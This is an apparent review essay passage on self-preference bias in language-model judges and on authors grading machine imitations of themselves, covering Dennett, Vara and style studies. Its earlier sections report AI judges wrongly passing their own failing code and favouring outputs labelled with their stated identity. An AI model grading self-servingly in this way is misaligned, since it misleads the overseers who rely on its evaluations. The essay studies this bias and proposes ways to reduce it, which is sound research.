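Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on judges that mark each requirement as met or not met. Their clearest results come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each requirement there is a test that a program passes or fails when a computer runs it, so nobody has to rely on opinion to know whether the judge was right. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

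ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge, wrongly passed 29.7% of the tests that its own programs had failed and 16.6% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 1.8. A judge that is equally lenient to all models would have a ratio of 1.

To test familiarity, Pombal and colleagues ranked the texts by their perplexity for each judge and calculated the ratio within the quarter with the lowest perplexity. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each text, then calculated separate ratios for its own texts that it recognised and those it did not. The tests covered nine models whose internal probabilities researchers can access.

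| Task | Least surprising quarter | Recognised as own | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

If familiarity explained all of the self-preference, the ratios in the first column should all be close to 1. The ratio for programming was 1.48, so some self-preference remained among texts that were all fairly predictable to the judge. The matching was rough, though, and a judge's own programs may still have been the least surprising ones within that quarter. The other two tasks are weak tests of familiarity because these judges showed little self-preference on them overall.

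When judges did not recognise their own programs, they wrongly passed 28% fewer of the failing ones than they did for programs by unrelated models. This is hard to explain if familiarity is the main cause of leniency, because the unrecognised programs came from the same model as the recognised ones.

However, a judge may be more likely to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct. The unrecognised programs would then be the ones that looked wrong, and the judge would have failed them regardless of who wrote them. Huntley's experiments with disguised voices and handwriting had the same problem. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a correlation of 0.63 between models recognising their own wrong answers and preferring them, but a correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

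Changing the text should be a better test than sorting it. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both competing answers in the same style, one small Llama model's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But rewriting hides the author and removes familiar phrasing at the same time, so either change could explain the drop.

Judges might also have the same blind spots when grading as when writing. A model that misunderstands a programming problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when marking it. This could partly explain the most extreme result on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. Some of the gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But the ratio was still between 5 and 12 when Pombal and colleagues compared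 GPT-5 with one strong model at a time and counted only tests that both had failed.

Two programs can fail the same test because of different errors, so this check doesn't rule out a blind spot. Roytburg and colleagues came closer to ruling one out by comparing judges' wrong answers with identical wrong answers from other models. Their results stayed much the same, which suggests that blind spots don't explain all the surplus they found, at least in older models.

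### Likeness without wording

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of wording by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, 30 times over. Their choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

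The ten models then rated all the selections blind on a seven-point scale. Seven gave their own selections higher average marks than the others, but other judges also tended to rate highly the selections of the models that favored their own most. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. With those two included, it was 0.18 points, although a more cautious analysis of all ten found large differences between judges and no significant average effect.

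Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. That seems too strong, because every selection used sentences from the same list, so no model had the advantage of its own phrasing. The experiment does suggest that a model gives little extra credit for choices like its own unless the wording is also like its own. If that held for longer arguments, rewriting drafts in a neutral style would remove most of a model's self-preference. It might reduce a person's self-preference less, since people can recognise a favourite argument in anyone's words.

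### Changing the label

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Selections labelled as the judge's own received marks 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. Most judges both raised their marks for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's.

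They found a smaller effect with 90 AI-written research proposals, which they had first put into a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall marks by about 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues did the opposite, rating ideas close to their own as more feasible but less novel. Being close to one's own ideas is different from being labelled as one's own, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that models and people share the same biases.

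Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the judge's supposed identity instead of the label on the work. They noticed that GPT-4o often did not identify itself correctly when used through OpenAI's interface for programmers, which lacks the usual introductory instructions. They gave it a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" (Google's rival model) next to each.

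When researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which model it was, 52.7% of its answers favoured GPT, which is about chance. That share rose to 94.3% when they told it that it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also strongly favoured its own name over GPT when they told it that it was Gemini, but it had no clear preference when they told it that it was ChatGPT.

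Telling a model which model it was also affected more practical judgements. GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 0.15 points higher than a Gemini-powered one, but when told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 0.55 points lower.

The models may have been playing the role they were given, as people in the alien experiments may have done when asked to imagine that a theory was theirs. Lehr and colleagues tested this by instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased, which made little difference. That weakens the role-playing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model can play a loyal employee who claims to be neutral. None of these tasks involved a model grading its own writing, so they show that a stated identity can strongly affect a model's judgments, but not why models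 prefer their own text when they aren't told who wrote it.

In the medical study, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer. One possible reason the labels didn't increase the bias is that they were the models' real names, and a name works as an "own" label only if the judge recognizes it as its own. The label "your own selection" doesn't depend on this. The judges also saw all eight answers side by side, which may have given them more information than a label did.

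### An AI judge in place of the original

An AI judge built on the same model as the emulation may, like the original, give extra marks to work that resembles its own. The two biases could also reinforce each other, because an emulation's draft combines an imitation of the original's reasoning with the underlying model's wording. The original and the judge may each favor the draft for its resemblance to their own work, one in reasoning and the other in wording, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

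The judge's instructions could also bias it towards drafts labelled as its own. A team might tell the judge to assess drafts as a particular researcher would, using the same description it gave the emulation of that researcher. If the team then labelled the drafts with the researcher's name, the judge might favour them, just as GPT-4o favoured whichever model it was told it was. Nobody seems to have tested this with emulations, but a team can easily avoid it by giving the judge neutral instructions and unlabelled drafts.

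Choosing a different model from the same developer as the judge may not avoid this bias. On the programming tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed the failures of gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving a whole family of models for judging, but warns that models from different families may still share preferences because their training data overlap. A panel of judges can also help. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from about 20 to about 4, even though GPT-5 was one of the five.

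As with a human original, the bias matters most when the judge compares the emulation's drafts with other people's papers. Before using a related model as the judge, a team could have models from several other families rank the same drafts and papers. If the related model consistently ranks the emulation's drafts higher than the other models do, the team should not use it for this comparison.

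## Living authors judging machine imitations of themselves

Very few people have publicly judged a machine imitation of their own work. They include a philosopher, a novelist and several academics who trained models on their own papers. These cases are closer to a person grading an emulation of themselves than the experiments on accents or conference papers are, but they are much less rigorous. Most are the opinions of one person or a small team, who usually knew which text the machine had written.

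### Daniel Dennett's answers and the machine's

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher best known for his work on consciousness and on what it means to have beliefs. In the early 2020s, a team led by philosophers trained GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on his writing. Schwitzgebel (2025), a member of the team, reports in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the training material consisted of 15 books and 269 articles. For each of ten philosophical questions, the team collected one answer from Dennett and four from the model.

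According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett told a reporter that most of the imitations were pretty good, but a few were nonsense or obviously failed to grasp his views. He said a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado".

Signing on to an answer means agreeing with it, not necessarily thinking it good philosophy. Schwitzgebel thought the model's answers captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked his wit. Dennett summed up the 40 answers in a few sentences instead of marking them one by one, so we can't tell from his verdict whether he would have ranked them well.

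He could hardly have judged the answers blind, because he had written the fifth answer to each question himself and would have known that the other four were the machine's. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) also state in *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications* that they consulted him when comparing training methods and evaluating the outputs. But he distrusted the technology, calling GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist", and wanted laws against some uses of it. That distrust didn't necessarily make him a harsh judge, since someone who thinks imitations are dangerous because they are convincing has a reason to find them convincing.

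The team also asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer from each set of five. They picked correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the team had expected at least 80%. The question that misled them most was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose a machine answer saying that some robots already have them. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, which said that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them.

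The experts had a good reason for their mistake. For most of his career, Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it will do, and he thought chess computers met this test. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but his later writing was only a small part of his work. Schwitzgebel concludes that the machine's answer was arguably closer to Dennett's published work than Dennett's own answer was.

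Dennett doesn't seem to have said what he thought of that answer. If he had marked it wrong, his grade would have reflected his current opinion but not what his books say. A researcher's emulation will have the same problem, because papers written over 20 years contain views the researcher has since dropped. The researcher is an excellent judge of mistakes they have already corrected, since they no longer share those blind spots with the emulation, but they may be too hard on a defensible position because they no longer hold it. One remedy is to give recent writing more weight in training, though Schwitzgebel warns that relying too heavily on a small amount of text can produce strange results.

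Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him, argues that such systems have to trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, while a very inventive one would stop resembling anyone in particular. Novelty also makes the replica harder for the original author to grade. The author can compare its answer to an old question with a view they already hold, but on a new question they have to form a view, and reading the replica's answer first may shape the view they then use to grade it. Having the author write a short answer before reading the replica's would be a sensible precaution.

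### What outside readers preferred

The experts on Dennett guessed who wrote each answer, not how good it was. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers about style and quality separately. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models from 2024 and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes then followed the same instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

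Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 people trained as writers and 516 other people with a college education.

| AI system | Readers | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions and examples only | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
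| Given instructions and examples only | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| Trained on the author's works | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Trained on the author's works | General readers | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For example, the trained writers' ratio for style was 8.16 once the model had learned from the author's works. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the two odds are 2.85 and 0.35, and their ratio is about 8.1. The first two rows of the table are the paper's ratios converted back into percentages.

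Training the AI on an author's works improved its imitation of style more than its quality. After the training, trained writers chose the AI's text more often, by 45 percentage points for style and 31 for quality. Among general readers, the increases were 29 and 13 points. An author who grades an imitation of their own work on likeness could therefore see much more progress than one who grades it on quality.

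The human competitors were also imitating other writers, so the experiment doesn't show that readers prefer a machine to Rushdie. It also doesn't show how the 50 authors would have judged the passages. The general readers barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.08 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their 70% is an average of very different tastes. The trained writers agreed much more. Some of them had also written passages for the experiment. They never judged their own, but they might have been expected to favour work by people with the same training, which makes their preference for the trained model more convincing.

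The trained model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and it did no better for authors who had published more. So a researcher may not need an unusually long publication record to get a good imitation, although a novelist's complete works can contain far more text than most researchers' papers.

### Vauhini Vara's unpublished novel

Vauhini Vara, a novelist and Pulitzer Prize finalist, discusses Chakrabarty's research in The New Yorker's *What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?* She persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her own work. In an interview in Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, she says the model was trained on all her earlier writing and given a description of her work. She then compared the passages it produced with passages from a novel she had not yet published.

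Vara would not have been surprised by a good imitation of her first novel, because the model had been trained on it. But she prides herself on doing something new in every book, so she didn't expect the model to imitate one it hadn't been trained on. She was horrified as well as fascinated, and said the result "hurt my sense of my own originality".

Vara's readers struggled to tell her writing from the machine imitations. One of them, the novelist Karan Mahajan, has known her for decades and is familiar with her work. A mutual friend had predicted that he would do much better than the others, but he misidentified her writing too. One of the interviewers adds that Vara herself could not always recognize her voice in the samples.

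These mistakes are weaker evidence about the novel than they seem, because Vara chose passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple she believed could pass for AI. Readers might have recognised randomly chosen passages much more easily. Their errors also don't measure quality, since a reader can mistake a good page for a machine's or a dull one for hers.

Her conclusion about originality also depends on what the description contained. If it included the events of a passage, the model only supplied the way they were told, and she had still invented them. Researchers could draw the same hasty conclusion. If a researcher gave an emulation the central idea of an unpublished paper and it wrote a convincing argument for it, that would show that the researcher's way of arguing is predictable, but not that anyone could have predicted the idea.

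Vara's reaction suggests a problem that the toy model in the first section leaves out. The imitation changed her opinion of her own work, and she expects to be more critical as she revises the novel. An original who grades drafts against their own work might likewise change their standard along the way. After reading ten fluent imitations of a favourite kind of argument, they may start to find it trite and mark down every draft that uses it, including good ones. One novelist's account can't show how common this is, but a team could check for it by having the original re-grade a few early drafts at the end.

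Mahajan and Vara disagreed about how much style matters. Mahajan suggested that authors sometimes care about it more than readers do. He could imagine preferring an AI-written book with a better plot and less of Vara's voice to one she wrote herself. Vara replied that style can't be separated from the rest of a book, because word choice is tied to how the narrator thinks. Both views could apply to research. Readers of a paper won't miss the imitated researcher's pet phrases, but the researcher may be right to object if the emulation reaches their conclusion by a route they would never take.

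V. V. Ganeshananthan, who took part in the interview, once read a sentence that a student had attributed to her novel *Brotherless Night*. It sounded like her, but she didn't remember it and had to search the book to find out that she hadn't written it. An author shown a passage with a false label could easily be in the same position, since few people remember every sentence they have written.

### Edited drafts that felt authentic

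The strongest experimental evidence about how people judge likeness to themselves concerns personal writing, not research or fiction. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people who each chose six kinds of text in which their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two unaided. For the other four, they supplied the details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini that did not imitate anyone, and edited it to sound like themselves.

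Participants rated how well each text captured their personal style. On average, they rated the edited drafts almost the same as the texts they had written alone. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and the true figure probably lies between −0.17 and 0.19.

An automatic measure of style, based on a model trained to place texts by the same author close together regardless of topic, gave a different result. By this measure, editing made the drafts more like the participant's own writing and less like the AI's, but they were still closer to the AI's style. The edited drafts also varied less between participants than the unaided texts did.

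In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) reanalysed the data and measured the gap. Two unaided texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.70. The AI drafts had a similarity of 0.50 to the participant's unaided writing, and the edited drafts 0.55, so editing closed only about a quarter of the gap. Baumler and colleagues caution that the edited and unaided texts were for different tasks, which could make them less alike. That can't explain much of the gap, because the two unaided texts were also for different tasks.

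The participants weren't necessarily wrong, since the measure may respond to habits they don't consider part of their style. Some people also deliberately added clichés that others would have removed. Still, the correlation between the participants' ratings and the measure was only 0.24. That figure includes every draft before and after editing, so some of the correlation may arise only because editing tended to raise both scores. It is poor evidence that people could tell which of their edited drafts was most like their own writing.

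This weakens the case for trusting the person being imitated even on fidelity, the question they seemed best placed to judge. People may accept a text as their own because nothing in it strikes them as foreign, which is a much easier test than whether they would have written it. The effort of editing may also have made them more generous. The study can't separate these causes, and participants rated how authentic and usable the texts were, not whether an argument was sound. They also supplied invented details and didn't intend to send the letters.

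Newer models can imitate a writer's style more closely than those edited drafts did. Maier and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one sample of each participant's unaided writing and had them write from the same details. The models' texts had an average similarity of about 0.65 to the participant's other unaided text, and were more similar to it than the edited drafts on nearly 80% of the tasks. The comparison favored the models, because they had a sample to copy while the participants had started from a generic draft. The participants never saw these imitations, so nobody knows whether they would have found them more authentic, or better.

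Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, were less impressed by six models available in January 2026. They had the models imitate 100 people who write product reviews, and most of the models wrote in a style clearly distinct from the reviewers' own. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied many sentences and phrases from the reviews it was given. An original might give copied passages high marks for both fidelity and quality because they are the original's own work. It would therefore be wise to search an emulation's drafts for copied text before anyone grades them.

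### When the original dislikes the imitation

An imitated author may also judge too harshly. People may mark a text down because they know that AI wrote it, and the person it imitates has more reasons to dislike it. The adults Carson and colleagues surveyed gave lower marks to the works they had made with AI, but they were comparing different works, so the gap can't be attributed to a label.

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues provides indirect evidence about how suspicion of AI authorship affects blind readers. When the models had received only instructions and examples, the trained writers judging blind were less likely to choose a passage the more confidently an automatic detector classified it as AI-written. The odds of being chosen were 6.3 times as high for a passage at the bottom of the detector's scale as for one at the top when readers judged style, and about 7.5 times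 as high when they judged quality. The writing features the researchers measured, especially clichés, accounted for only 16% of this penalty.

The rest could come from unmeasured faults, or from readers guessing that a machine had written the passage and marking it down for that reason. The penalty largely disappeared for models trained on an author's works, whose passages the detector flagged only 3% of the time. General readers showed no such penalty even for the cruder imitations. If suspicion was part of the cause, it mattered most to expert readers, and the writers being imitated are experts themselves.

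A personalised model may provoke less hostility than a general one. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary results from studies in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. People gave a writer more credit for a useful blog post produced with a model trained on the writer's own work than for an identical post produced with a general model. Many said the personalised output reflected the writer's past skill or effort. This suggests that the label "your emulation wrote this" may carry some of the credit of "you wrote this", although people can credit a writer for a text without thinking it good.

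Baumler and colleagues found little sign of hostility among their participants. After the experiment, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft when personal style mattered, while 20 would rather write alone. Those 20 put more weight on the drafts' lack of originality. But all 81 participants had agreed to take part in a study of writing with AI, and no one's career depended on the result.

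A fixed penalty for machine authorship would not change how an author ranks an emulation's drafts, but resentment could, since it may grow as the imitation improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three drafts have true qualities of 5, 7 and 8. If the imitated author deducts nothing from the weakest draft, half a point from the second and two points from the best, which reads uncomfortably like their own best work, the marks are 5, 6.5 and 6, and the best draft comes second. Neither Dennett nor Vara clearly behaved like this. Dennett praised the most convincing answers, and Vara directed most of her criticism at herself.

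These biases can also cancel out in an average. If half the authors in a study add a point to drafts by their machine imitations out of pride, and the other half subtract a point out of resentment, the average bias is zero even though every mark is wrong. Researchers should therefore report how much the bias varies between people as well as its average.

Human imitators would help to separate dislike of machines from dislike of being imitated. An author could grade pages written in their style by former students and by the emulation, first without labels and later, using different pages, with randomly assigned labels. If the author marks down only the pages labelled as AI, the label is causing the lower grades. If they are harsher than outside experts on every convincing imitation, even when they believe a student wrote it, they are reacting to the resemblance itself. Human imitations would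 also have helped in Dennett's case, because without them he could assume that any answer he hadn't written was the machine's.

### Researchers who trained models on their own papers

A study by Porsdam Mann and colleagues comes closest to a researcher grading an emulation of themselves. They trained four versions of GPT-3 on papers by members of their own team, then had the models draft introductions to real and hypothetical papers from a title and abstract. They evaluated the results informally and concluded that the personalised models did better than ordinary GPT-3.

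They don't mention hiding which model had written what, and they had several reasons to be generous, since they had written the training papers, built the models and proposed the idea. The comparison was also easy to win, because the ordinary GPT-3 had no special training in writing academic introductions. A personalised model could have beaten it by learning the format without learning anything about how a particular author thinks. A model trained on other bioethicists' papers would have been a better comparison. If they had preferred their own models to that one and outside readers had not, that would have suggested bias.

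No published experiment seems to have had researchers blindly grade a model trained on their own papers against suitable alternatives. The small blind test in *MirrorMind* comes closest, but its judges may not have been the scholars being imitated.

Laacke and Gauckler, two critics of Porsdam Mann and colleagues, argue that a person's writing reflects their prejudices and blind spots as well as their strengths, so a model trained on it may reproduce those faults. Resnik and Hosseini add that such faults may be especially hard to identify when they lie in someone's ethical framework or cultural assumptions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues agree that this is probably true, but reply that the same faults appear in papers people write by hand.

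Porsdam Mann and colleagues rely on careful checking by the human author to maintain standards. That should catch invented references and plain factual errors, but it is least reliable for the faults the critics describe, because the model learned those faults from the person checking. They also suggest having language models look for such biases. A general model might detect an assumption that is unusual outside the author's field, but it could easily miss one that is common in the literature it learned from.
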